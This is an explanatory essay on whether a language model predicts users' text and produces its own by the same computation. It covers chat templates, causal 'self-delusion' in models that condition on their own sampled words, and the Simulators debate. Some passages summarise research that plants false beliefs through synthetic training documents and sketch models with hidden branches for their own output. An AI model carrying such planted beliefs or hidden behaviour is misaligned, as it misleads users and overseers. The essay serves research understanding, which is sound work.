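# Predicting others and producing its own text: one computation or two in a next-token predictor?

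## How a language model reads a conversation and writes its turn

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Chatbots run on such networks. While processing a person's question, the network predicts the person's next word. When the chatbot answers, the same network predicts the assistant's next word, and software turns that prediction into the reply. People have long asked whether humans use one computation or two to predict others and compose their own replies. The question needs some care before it can apply to a language model, which doesn't hear or speak.

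### From text to a next-token distribution

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary (a word, part of a word, a digit, a punctuation mark, sometimes a single space), and replaces each token with its number, so the network never handles text directly. In OpenAI's guide to the conversation format of its openly released gpt-oss models, the digit 2 is 17, the digit 4 is 19 and the full stop is 13. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens, because two of its four spaces are separate tokens.

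One run of the network over a sequence is a forward pass. A vendor's handbook, Modular's *How does LLM inference work*, lays out the steps. Each token number becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on itself and on earlier positions, while a mask blocks the later ones. The output of the last layer at a given position then becomes a list of scores, one for each entry in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

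p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), which gives the probability of each possible token at position t+1 given all the tokens up to t. A forward pass produces such a distribution at every position, so a sequence of 500 tokens gives 500 distributions.

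In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous collection of text and check, at each position, what probability p it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p over all positions. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. An optimisation procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to lower the loss, over a vast number of tokens. The result is a base model. Its training text includes plays, interviews and forum threads, so it contains the lines of many speakers, none of whom is the model. Given half an interview, a base model will typically finish the answer and then write the interviewer's next question.

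Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers continue the training on example conversations, usually counting only the assistant's tokens in the loss. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of reply that score well more likely. After post-training, the network still continues a sequence of tokens, as it did before. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library for such models, presents this as the main thing to understand about them.

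### One conversation, one sequence

A chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into that sequence. In the simplest example in OpenAI's guide, a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" The network receives a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a marker that separates this header from the contents, the question itself, a marker that closes the message, the opening marker again, and the word "assistant". The sequence ends there, after fourteen tokens. The markers are numbered vocabulary entries like any other; the opening marker is 200006. The words "user" and "assistant" are role tokens, which show whose message follows. The format also has system, developer and tool roles. The network receives even the assistant's identity, ChatGPT, as text at the start of a system message.

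In the reading phase, the network processes the fourteen tokens together. At the end of the user's header, the distribution has to cover all the ways a user might begin a message. After "What is 2 +", far fewer continuations are plausible. These forecasts of the user normally go unused, because the user's actual next token is already in the sequence. Serving software often skips the last step of the arithmetic at these positions to save time, but it can perform that step on request. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* documents a setting, off by default, that returns the logits for the prompt's tokens, which can be used to score how likely the prompt was.

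Writing starts from the distribution at the fourteenth token, the word "assistant". The software picks one token from it, either the most probable one or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The network then computes a new distribution for the longer sequence, reusing stored intermediate results for the earlier positions, and the software picks again. In the example from OpenAI, this loop runs 36 times. The model first generates working notes (the user asks a simple sum, provide the answer) in a channel that the user is not meant to see. It then closes that message and opens another, and this time the model generates the word "assistant" in the header. Finally, it generates the eight tokens of the answer and a stop token, at which the software ends the loop.

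If the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?", the software feeds the whole conversation back to the model as a new, longer sequence. The assistant's first turn now differs slightly from what the model wrote, because the software has replaced the stop token with the ordinary closing marker and removed the working notes, which it keeps only when the model is in the middle of using a tool. The model reads the rest of that turn as input, between the user's two questions.

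People can also write parts of the assistant's turn. In Hugging Face's example, a user wants an answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The developer types the first few characters of the JSON into the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. This typed text is called a prefill, though Modular and many engineers also use "prefill" for the entire reading phase. An own turn is text that the software has sampled from the model. The role token is the same in both cases.

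Templates follow different conventions for marking the speakers. Hugging Face compares two chat models that different teams made from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Zephyr-7B puts a user token or an assistant token before each message. Mistral-7B-Instruct brackets the user's messages and doesn't label the assistant's, so the assistant's turn is whatever follows the closing bracket. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers. If the software leaves out the tokens that open the assistant's turn, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

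### Looking inside the network

A network computes a vector for each token at each layer, and the numbers in these vectors are called activations. Researchers can record every activation during a forward pass, which nobody can do with a brain.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's activations to detect a property, such as whether a passage is in French. The most common kind uses a single direction w and classifies an activation vector h by whether w·h exceeds a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but the network may not use it.

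Steering tests whether the model uses a direction v. Researchers replace h with h + αv in the middle of a forward pass, where α sets the strength of the intervention, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. If adding the supposed "French" direction makes the model answer in French, the direction affects behaviour, although a large enough α will disturb the output somehow for almost any direction.

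### The same question about people

In neuroscience, much of the interest in shared machinery comes from mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Researchers discovered them in 1992 in the premotor cortex of macaques, an area previously thought only to control movement. Many concluded that an observer understands an action by simulating it with the machinery that would carry it out. Firing on both occasions doesn't establish this, because a cell could carry different information each time. Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023) tested whether the information was the same in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions*. Two monkeys lifted, twisted or shifted identical-looking objects and watched a person do the same. At most moments, the 177 mirror neurons did not encode the watched action the way they encoded the performed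 one, though about 20% of them had a shared code for some stretches of time.

Studies of whole populations of cells suggest that the neural activity for watching an action partly overlaps with the activity for performing it. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, extracted the ten main patterns of variation from the activity of mirror neurons while monkeys watched. Those patterns accounted for 67.2% of the variance during watching and 26.7% during performing. In humans the overlap seems to depend on the brain area. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, recorded from two paralysed volunteers who either intended a hand movement or watched one. In one participant's motor cortex only 7 recorded units responded in both conditions, compared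 with 76 in a parietal area. All of these findings are correlational, and a causal test may require silencing mirror neurons during observation in ways that present techniques don't allow, according to *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*.

The best-known case that producing and understanding language share machinery is Pickering and Garrod's *An integrated theory of language production and comprehension* (2013). They define a production process as one that runs from a higher level of language to a lower one, from meaning through grammar to sound, and a comprehension process as one that runs the other way. They propose that listeners use production processes to predict what a speaker will say. In what they call the simulation route, the listener covertly imitates what she has heard, infers the intention behind it, and feeds that intention into her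 forward model, a fast internal simulation that normally forecasts the results of her own acts, adjusting for differences between herself and the speaker. They accept that there is also an association route, in which people predict others from past experience of perceiving others, much as they predict the path of a falling object.

Both routes can lead to the same prediction, so a correct guess about a speaker's next word is weak evidence of which one the listener used. Investigators have to rely on more indirect evidence. People name a picture of a dog faster if they have just heard "dot", which is similar in sound but not in meaning, so the sounds they hear must affect the process that assembles the sounds they speak. Muscles in listeners' tongues and lips also become active when they hear speech. People predict the flight of a dart better from a video of themselves throwing it than from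 a video of someone else. Experience of watching is hard to accept as the explanation, because few people have watched themselves throw darts.

Whichever side is right, the question is well posed for a person. She has one body and one voice, so it is a plain fact which utterances are hers. Her brain issues a motor command for her own acts but not for other people's, and it uses a copy of that command to cancel the sensations she should expect. This is why, as Pickering and Garrod note, people cannot tickle themselves. Brain lesions can also impair speaking and understanding unequally. *Models linking production and comprehension* gives patients with such lesions as a traditional argument for separate systems, and the classic neurological model, with its two pathways, rests mainly on these cases. A single-system account has to explain those patients, just as a two-system account has to explain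 the dog and the dot.

A language model reads both the user's text and the assistant's text as tokens and predicts the next token after each one. It has no voice or motor command to mark some of the words as its own, and a base model has a turn only once someone samples from it and attributes the output to a speaker. Whether a model does the same thing when it predicts the user's next word and when it produces the assistant's depends on what "the same" means. It could mean that one mathematical function covers both cases, that the same internal components are used in both, or that the network represents a belief or a mood in the same way whichever speaker holds it. A model might meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Post-training could also change the answer, because it singles out one speaker for special treatment.

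## The argument from architecture: one function for every speaker

In nearly every chatbot now in use, one mathematical function both predicts other people's text and produces the chatbot's own, and the proof takes a few lines. But the proof doesn't show that both tasks use the same computation, because a single function can contain separate machinery for separate speakers.

### One product for the whole transcript

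Take a transcript as a sequence of tokens x_1, …, x_T, and count the speakers' labels among the tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x_1, …, x_T) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

Every probability distribution over sequences factorises in this way, so the formula alone establishes nothing about machinery. Someone could take the factors for Ann's lines from one network and the factors for Bob's lines from another, multiply them, and still have a valid probability for the conversation. In a language model, however, one network f with one fixed set of weights θ supplies them all:

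p( · | x_1, …, x_t) = f_θ(x_1, …, x_t)

The brackets on the right contain only token numbers. A developer could record whether each token was typed or sampled, but that record would not be an input to f. Two runs with the same tokens therefore give the same next-token distribution, even if a person typed every token in one and the software sampled half of them in the other.

The network finishes computing the distribution before the software draws a token from it, compares it with a token already in the transcript, or throws it away, so these uses can't affect that computation. The network therefore evaluates f both when it forecasts the user's next word and when it supplies the assistant's. The two cases differ in the prefix, whose last speaker label is different, and in how the software uses the result.

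### Tea or coffee

Suppose a base model receives the text "Ann: Tea or coffee? Bob:" and gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3, and all other tokens combined 0.1.

A researcher with a recording of the conversation can score it with this forward pass. If Bob said "coffee", the loss is −log₂ 0.3, or 1.74 bits. If he had said "tea", the loss would have been 0.74 bits.

A developer who wants a chatbot called Bob can use the same forward pass to write his line. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "tea" if the number is below 0.6, "coffee" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and some other token if it is higher. Over many runs, Bob asks for coffee 30% of the time. Before the draw, every multiplication in the network is the same as in the researcher's run.

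The two runs also match afterwards. Suppose the draw gives "coffee", and at Ann's next line the network gives "Milk?" a probability of 0.5. Leaving the labels aside, the exchange has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, where 0.3 comes from Bob's line and 0.5 from Ann's. These factors are the same whether a developer types Bob's answer and samples Ann's reply, or the reverse.

### What real systems add

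Deployed systems rarely sample straight from the distribution. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, and with "all other tokens" treated as a single token, the probabilities in the example become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of zero, which engineers call greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so Bob never drinks coffee. Bob's behavior in the generated text can therefore differ considerably from what the network predicts. Temperature is the closest thing an ordinary chatbot has to a built-in difference between predicting and producing, and it is applied outside the network.

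*LLM-42* (2026) describes two schedules, one that reads tokens in parallel and one that writes them one at a time. Both give the same results because a mask prevents each position from using later ones. In the first layer, the vector at position 5 depends on tokens 1 to 5. In the second layer, it depends on the first-layer vectors at positions 1 to 5, which depend on the same five tokens. The same holds in every later layer, so adding a sixth token doesn't change the vectors at position 5. The network could therefore recompute from the tokens everything that the software stores and reuses while writing (two vectors per layer for each token, a "key" and a "value").

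On real hardware the agreement is only approximate. Computers round every intermediate result, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. If 4 + 4 comes first, the sum is 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) uses this effect to explain why a prompt can get a different answer in a batch with other prompts than it gets alone, even at a temperature of zero. Fast software picks its order of summation according to the shape of the operation, and batching can change that shape. Usually only the last digits of the scores change, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, that can reverse their order, and the texts diverge from that point. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports such reversals in greedy decoding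 across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With 32-bit numbers, which round less coarsely, the variation nearly disappeared. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that use custom routines to give bit-for-bit identical output however the requests are batched.

Reading a long prompt and writing a single token use operations of different shapes, which can round differently, so in principle the last digits of the activations could carry a faint trace of whether the network was reading or writing. It is hard to see how a network would learn to use this trace, because pretraining processes whole sequences in parallel and never exposes the network to the rounding of step-by-step writing. That rounding also changes with the hardware and the batch. The problem is more serious for experimenters, since rounding could explain a difference between activations recorded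 during writing and those recorded during a later reading. Researchers who compare the two have reason to check for this first. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how these numerical shifts affect activations and the probes applied to them.

The proof also requires identical tokens, which chat software doesn't always preserve. The software may delete the working notes from an assistant's turn before the model reads that turn again, as in the gpt-oss format. A model can also write "coffee" as two tokens where the tokenizer would turn a typed "coffee" into one. The network then receives a different input, so a different output doesn't contradict the argument.

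### Where the argument fails

The argument applies to any model that maps a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next token and applies the same rule at every position. Transformers with masked attention and older recurrent networks that read from left to right meet this condition, but some other designs do not.

An encoder-decoder model, such as Google's T5, has two stacks of layers with largely separate weights. The encoder processes the input, and each position in it can draw on all the others, including later ones. The decoder writes the output from left to right, drawing on the encoder's final vectors. If Ann's question goes into the encoder and Bob's answer comes out of the decoder, the two speakers' words pass through different weights. The encoder doesn't produce next-token distributions, so there is no forecast of Ann's words to compare with the production of Bob's. A developer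 could still get a forecast of Ann's words by starting her line in the decoder, which would then process them exactly as it processes Bob's. The asymmetry depends on where the software divides input from output, regardless of who is speaking.

Prefix language models are an intermediate case. They have a single stack of layers, but positions within the prompt draw on each other in both directions, and only the reply has the mask. The weights are the same for prompt and reply, yet the function has acquired a second argument, the length k of the prompt:

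f_θ(x_1, …, x_t ; k)

In the dialogue "Ann: Tea or coffee? Bob: coffee", Bob's answer is the sixth token if each word and each speaker label counts as one token. If a person types the answer as part of the prompt, k is 6, and the vectors for Ann's question depend on Bob's answer. If the software samples the answer, k is 5, and those vectors do not depend on it. The distribution for the seventh token can therefore differ between the two runs, even though all six tokens are the same. In such a model, the origin of a token can affect the computation. The model's predictions of tokens inside the prompt are also worthless, because the position that should predict "coffee" already uses it as input.

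The argument also does not apply to diffusion language models, which start from a block of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, because they do not write by predicting the next token. Nor would it apply to a model that passed a vector from one writing step to the next without converting it into a token. Typed text would come without such a vector, so the network would receive different inputs for its own words than for other people's.

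### Four senses of "the same computation"

The architecture of an ordinary masked transformer guarantees that the same function handles every speaker and that the same stored weights implement it. Neither fact shows that the model predicts the user's text and produces the assistant's by the same computation. For any two functions, A for the user's text and B for the assistant's, we can define a function f that equals A when the latest role token is "user" and B when it is "assistant". A single network can implement f even if A and B have nothing in common. Similarly, a brain with entirely separate systems for speaking and listening is one function of its inputs and current state, but that doesn't support Pickering and Garrod's account.

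A third sense of "the same computation" is that the same components are active. A network that learned from English and French text uses one set of weights for both, but when it continues a French sentence, the parts that deal with English spelling may contribute nothing. Some networks have this kind of branching in their design. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token on the basis of that token's current vector. Training might lead the router to send words in the assistant's turn to experts 3 and 7 and words in the user's turn to experts 1 and 5. The two speakers' words would then pass through different weights in those layers, and the network would still be one function. Typed and sampled copies of the same transcript would still get the same experts, because the router works only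 from vectors that the tokens determine. (Some implementations cap the number of tokens per expert, which lets other text in the batch influence the choice.)

Some evidence suggests that certain components affect some speakers and not others. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tests this by steering an assistant model along features, which are directions in its activations found with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many such features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable property. In one group of six features, five affected the Assistant and the personas it adopted in role-play but not characters in stories. Another group made speakers more like the Assistant, for example by turning a role-played persona into an over-eager helper. At layer 9 these features didn't affect story characters, but at layers 17 and 22 they did. A single set of weights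 can therefore contain parts that affect only some speakers, and which speakers they affect can vary with depth. However, steering shows only the effect of artificially changing activations along a direction, and a result from an assistant model may not hold for a base model.

The last sense concerns the information that the components use. Components can be shared without variables being shared, and vice versa, just as a bank can run one adding routine on every customer's balance or two different routines on the same balance. Suppose Bob has mentioned that he slept badly, and the network's activations encode something like "wants to stay awake". At Ann's next line, the network might use the same direction for Ann's wishes, with a different value. It might have a separate direction for each character. Or it might use the information about Bob's tiredness again, because Ann is likely to respond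 to it. A single f is compatible with all three cases, and only measurements of the activations, such as probes for the current speaker and the other speaker, can distinguish them.

### The simulator and its characters

The view that a pretrained network is not any of its speakers is best known from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compares the network, which it calls GPT, to a law of physics. Such a law governs both goal-directed animals and rocks, and it would be odd to attribute an animal's goals to the law. Janus distinguishes the simulator, the trained rule that turns a text into a prediction, from the simulacra, the characters and things that appear when someone applies the rule repeatedly. Ann and Bob are simulacra. They can have opposite aims in the same scene, and both can disappear when the scene changes.

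Earlier writing about AI risk had mostly assumed that the trained system and the agent that acts are the same, which tends to hold in reinforcement learning. janus argues that they are separate in GPT. The essay cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who had compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. It also argues that the writing happens outside the network: "It's we who choose to sample tokens from GPT's predictions". During pretraining, the network never generates text or influences its own prompts, so the training gives it no incentive to control them.

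Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that the simulator picture adds much to the plain description that a model predicts which token would appear next in the training data. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gives a case where the plain description fits a model's behavior better. When writing in the voice of a character known for honesty, a model will review a film that doesn't exist. A faithful simulation of an honest person would admit that she had never heard of the film, but the likely continuation of text that begins like a film review is more of the review.

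A more technical complaint comes from *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*. The word "simulation" suggests one definite Bob, whereas a prediction has to cover all the people who might have produced the text so far. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, puts the simulator picture in a form that allows for this, as marginalising over possible characters. That means taking a weighted average over the characters c:

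p(next | text) = Σ_c p(c | text) · p(next | text, c)

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of Bob. The first chooses tea with probability 0.9, coffee with 0.05 and something else with 0.05. The second has probabilities of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15. The averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same distribution as before. Once "coffee" is in the transcript, the probability of the second Bob rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.3, or about 92%. The software's random draw has largely determined which Bob this is, and the same word in a recording of a real Bob would have shifted the prediction by exactly the same amount. A defender of janus answered the complaint by saying that he had always thought of a simulation as a distribution over worlds. The critic agreed that this was the right reading of the original essay, so on this point the two sides seem to differ mainly over the word "simulation".

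The critic's other argument, that a model can predict text very well and still generate it very badly, is harder to answer. Suppose an existing language model is given a new token that means "I am generating" and never occurs in the training data. If the model assigns this token a probability of 1% at every position, its loss rises by only about 0.0145 bits per token. But a sampled text of 1,000 tokens has a 99.996% chance of containing the token, and after it appears the model can output anything without further increasing its loss on the training data.

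A second construction avoids even the small increase in training loss. It uses training texts in which the first 30 tokens are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A hash is easy to check but very hard to invert, so when the model generates such a text from the beginning, the two halves will almost never match. A network that can check the hash could behave normally when the halves match and very differently when they don't. Mismatched texts never occur in training, so this would not affect the loss.

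Both models satisfy the identity argument, since each is one function with no record of who wrote what. But in effect each has one branch for text from the world and another for its own text, because a text's origin can be inferred from its tokens. The critic notes that a perfect predictor couldn't have such a branch, since its samples would have exactly the distribution of the data, but real models are imperfect. They also tend to fall into repetitive loops that are rare in human writing, which the critic offers, with some doubt, as everyday evidence of a gap between prediction and generation. None of this is evidence that pretraining actually builds a branch for the model's own text, but it does show that being trained only to predict doesn't imply that a model cannot treat its own output differently.

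### Does a base model have a turn of its own?

Four runs of a base model could all end with the same transcript of a conversation between Ann and Bob. In the first, a person types everything. In the second, the software samples Bob's lines from the model, in the third Ann's, and in the fourth both, and the samples happen to match the transcript. The tokens are the same in all four runs, so the activations are too, apart from rounding. A probe for the model's own turns, meaning the text sampled from it, uses only these activations, so it would label the transcript the same way each time and be wrong in at least three of the runs.

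Whether a base model uses the same machinery for itself as for others can't be answered as posed, because "itself" doesn't refer to any of the speakers. Pretraining provides nothing comparable to a person's motor command, because every token comes from outside the model and every speaker's tokens count toward the loss in the same way.

The four runs prove that origin makes no difference to the network when the tokens are the same. But sampled texts may differ on average from human texts, and then the tokens are evidence of their origin. The strength of that evidence is the ratio q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is the probability that the software would write a text x and p(x) is the probability that x would occur in human writing. For a perfect model sampled at a temperature of 1, the ratio is 1 for every text, however long. Greedy decoding, however, always picks the most probable token. Suppose that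 token has a probability of 0.6 at each of twenty positions. If the forecasts are accurate, human text will follow the top choice at all twenty positions about 4 times in 100,000 (0.6 to the power of 20), whereas greedy software will do so every time. A network that compared its earlier forecasts with the tokens that followed could detect the difference.

Base models seem to respond to signals of this kind. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web text at different temperatures and tracked the entropy of its next-token distribution, a measure of spread that is zero when one token has all the probability. As the text grew, entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. So the model becomes more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens. This is far from recognising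 its own text, since predictable prose by anyone else should have much the same effect.

They also made a direct comparison using checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo-3 32B's training. The base checkpoint's entropy was essentially the same on its own text as on text by other models, and a difference emerged only with post-training. We would expect this from the ill-posedness argument. However, the other texts all came from assistant models, whose tidy prose may be easier to predict than a base model's own output, and that could hide a small effect. A network could also encode the origin of a text without any change in entropy. Asking a base model whether it wrote a passage wouldn't help much, because its answer would be another sampled continuation, which is poor evidence about the process that produced it.

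### Questions with an answer

The question becomes answerable when "self" and "other" are replaced with distinctions that exist in the tokens or the activations. One can ask whether the network represents the current speaker, whose line it is continuing, differently from the other people in the scene. Ann and Bob each become the current speaker in turn, so this question makes sense for a base model even if nobody samples from it. One can also ask whether the network responds to signs that a text came from its own distribution. Testing this requires comparing different texts, because the network performs the same computation on identical tokens, whoever wrote them.

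Post-training on one speaker's lines could turn the word "assistant" in a header into a switch between branches, like the role tokens that select A or B in the example above. An experimenter can test this by placing the same words under different labels and comparing the activations.

A harder question is whether an assistant model answers by predicting what a character called the Assistant would say. Anthropic's account of assistant models, the persona selection model, treats the Assistant as a persona and leaves open whether there might be sources of agency outside it. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tries to test this by training Qwen3-32B on artificial documents with claims of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". A model that merely predicts Qwen3 should then act as if X were true, while a model that answers from its own information should not. The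 model adopted harmless false beliefs to a moderate extent, and adopted beliefs that would have harmed the user much less. It didn't adopt the beliefs at all when the claims appeared only in the prompt.

Neither hypothesis straightforwardly predicts that pattern. The moderate effect could also have a more mundane explanation, since documents that keep repeating X may make a model more inclined to accept X, even if they also say X is false. In every condition, though, the reply came from a single f applied to a sequence of tokens, so the experimenters could not have predicted the result from the architecture.

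## The argument from causation: a model's own words as evidence

An ordinary language model responds to a word in its context in the same way whether a person typed it or the software sampled it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that this is a fault in any model that has to act. A person who writes a word may know something the model doesn't, so the word is evidence of what she knows. A sampled word comes from the model's own forecast and a random number, so it adds no information about the world. A model that gives both words the same weight will draw false conclusions from its own output, however well it predicts people.

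### Conditioning and intervention

Suppose a woman takes her car whenever she goes out and leaves it in the drive whenever she is at home. A neighbour who sees an empty drive can conclude that she is out. If he has just had the car towed away, he sees the same empty drive but can conclude nothing about where she is.

The neighbour who merely looks is conditioning. He considers all the occasions on which the drive is empty and asks on how many of them she is out. The neighbour who calls the tow truck is intervening, which statisticians write with the word "do". If she is out half the time, then

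P(out | drive empty) = 1

P(out | do(drive empty)) = 0.5

Conditioning on an event can change the probabilities of both its causes and its effects. An intervention on the event cuts it off from its usual causes, so it can change only the probabilities of its effects.

### A prize on the left or the right

In a slightly simpler version of the main example from Ortega and colleagues, a prize is on the left or the right with equal odds. The recorded players knew where it was and went there. A model trains on records of their moves and results, with no earlier information about where the prize was. It learns to predict these records as well as possible, giving "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and "prize" a probability of 1 after either move.

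Now the software lets the model play, without telling it where the prize is, and samples "left". If the model conditions on this move, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on left | left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The 1 and the 0 in front of the multiplication signs are the probabilities that a recorded player would go left when the prize was on the left and on the right. They describe people who knew the answer. The software's draw had no connection with the prize, so "left" had a probability of 0.5 wherever the prize was:

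P(prize on left | do(left)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The model that conditions on the drawn word assigns probability 1 to the prize being on that side, but half the time the prize is not there. If the software had drawn "right", the model would have assigned probability 1 to the prize being on the right. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. To avoid it, they say, an agent should learn from the effects of its actions and never from the actions themselves. They compare this rule to the copied motor command that prevents people from tickling themselves.

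The delusion requires a cause that the model can't see. If the model can see where the prize is, conditioning on the move and intervening on it give the same answer, because the move adds no information. The delusion also depends on the direction of causation. If the host waits for the player to move and then puts the prize on that side, going left does cause the prize to be on the left.

Fiction resembles this last case. When the software drew "coffee" for Bob, its forecast shifted towards Bob preferring coffee. This was not a delusion, because Bob exists only in the text and the word helps determine what he is like. The same kind of shift is a mistake when the text is about a real prize.

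### When losing looks like winning

In the prize game, the result corrects the delusion after one move, but the delusion can last when results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the model plays machine 3 first and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own move, the hypothesis that machine 3 is the best gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and each of the four rival hypotheses gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 20% before the game to 0.15 / 0.45, or 33%, even though the model lost. If the model instead treats the move as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the probability falls to 0.25 / 3.25, or about 8%.

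In one of the three simulated runs with conditioning, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In another, it settled on machine 2, and it found the best machine in only one run. In all three runs with intervention, the model ended up playing mostly the best machine.

Three runs are only an illustration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the 2,000-round game 100 times at each of many noise levels. At some noise levels, the learner that treated its own past moves as the expert's matched the expert. At others, it picked a machine at random and played it forever, so it was right one time in five. A slight change in the noise could switch it from one outcome to the other. The learner that did not treat its own moves as evidence matched the expert wherever the results carried any information.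 Swamy and colleagues connect this to a fault engineers had noticed in self-driving cars, where a controller that has access to its past actions keeps steering or braking because it has been doing so.

According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the delusion grows as more of the evidence about the hidden cause comes from the expert's choices rather than the world's responses. It is therefore worst when a reliable expert acts in an unpredictable world. In the slot-machine experiments, the deluded learner matched the expert over a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes.

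### The same mistake in a conversation

People who write text usually know things that the text doesn't mention. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper. Suppose the model gives "Maxwell" a probability of 10%, and the software happens to sample that name. If people who name an author in writing are right about 95% of the time, a model that conditions on the transcript will continue as though Maxwell were the author with a probability of around 95%, although the right figure is still 10%. The next paragraph may then describe Maxwell's other work, and the model will treat each invented detail as further evidence that the writer knows the subject.

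*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports errors of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-4. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and then supported the answer with the equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers presented such claims separately, the model often recognised them as false. One explanation, from the delusion argument, is that someone who writes that a number isn't prime normally knows a factorisation, so one is likely to follow the "no". The paper's explanation is that the model keeps to its earlier answer for consistency, and the transcripts fit both explanations.

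*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested how much a single sentence can change a model's choice. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence claiming that, on a second look, the model's second choice was correct. They analysed 201 cases in which the model would not otherwise have made that move. When the model's probability for its original choice was below 70%, the added sentence changed the preferred move every time. At 95% or above, it still did so in 62.5% of cases. Control sentences showed that most of the effect came from what the sentence claimed. The sentence would have had the same effect if the model had sampled it itself. Ortega and colleagues would predict the smaller effect at high confidence if the model had already extracted good evidence from the grid, though its confidence could also have other sources.

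### Training a model to discount its own actions

An ordinary language model can't compute both the conditional and the interventional forecast for one sequence of tokens, because it has only one output per sequence. Ortega and colleagues therefore recommend treating a token x and its sampled version do(x) as different symbols. With three tokens that can each be 0 or 1, there are 8 possible histories. If each token can also be observed or sampled, there are 64, and the model has to learn the right forecast for each history.

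To teach this, they propose a training procedure that uses an expert. In the prize game, the trainer would hide the prize and tell the expert, but not the model, where it is. The software then samples a move from the model and adds it to the history. The expert reveals the move she would have made, and the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to her move. They call this counterfactual teaching, because the model learns from an action that nobody took. Finally, the world responds to the model's actual move, and the model's forecast of the result counts towards the loss in the usual way.

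Suppose the model goes left. Over many games, the prize is there half the time, so the forecast settles at 0.5. If the model finds nothing, the expert always answers "right", and the model learns to go right next. The recorded players never went to the wrong side, so the model could not learn this from their games.

Larger recordings don't solve the problem. If the recorded player went right and the model goes left, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. The trainer can't switch to another recording that begins with "left" either, because the prize may be in a different place in that game. Ortega and colleagues treated learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and argued that it requires assumptions about the hidden causes.

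Experts who can comment on every move are expensive, but Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can do without them if it can try out its own actions in the environment. The results must eventually reveal the hidden cause, and early mistakes must be recoverable. Douglas and colleagues tested a simple version of this with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five change between games. The researchers trained a small transformer on games by experts who knew the whole code, and then on its own games, with failures marked. The second stage reduced their measure of delusion, the divergence between the model's forecast of success and the true odds, from 1.39 to 0.18. The model solved about as many padlocks as before, 17.1% compared with 16.3%. It couldn't have learned the hidden part of the code, but it had learned that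 flipping a switch didn't mean the setting was right.

Marking failures is essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text simply goes back into its training data, further training will only confirm its delusions.

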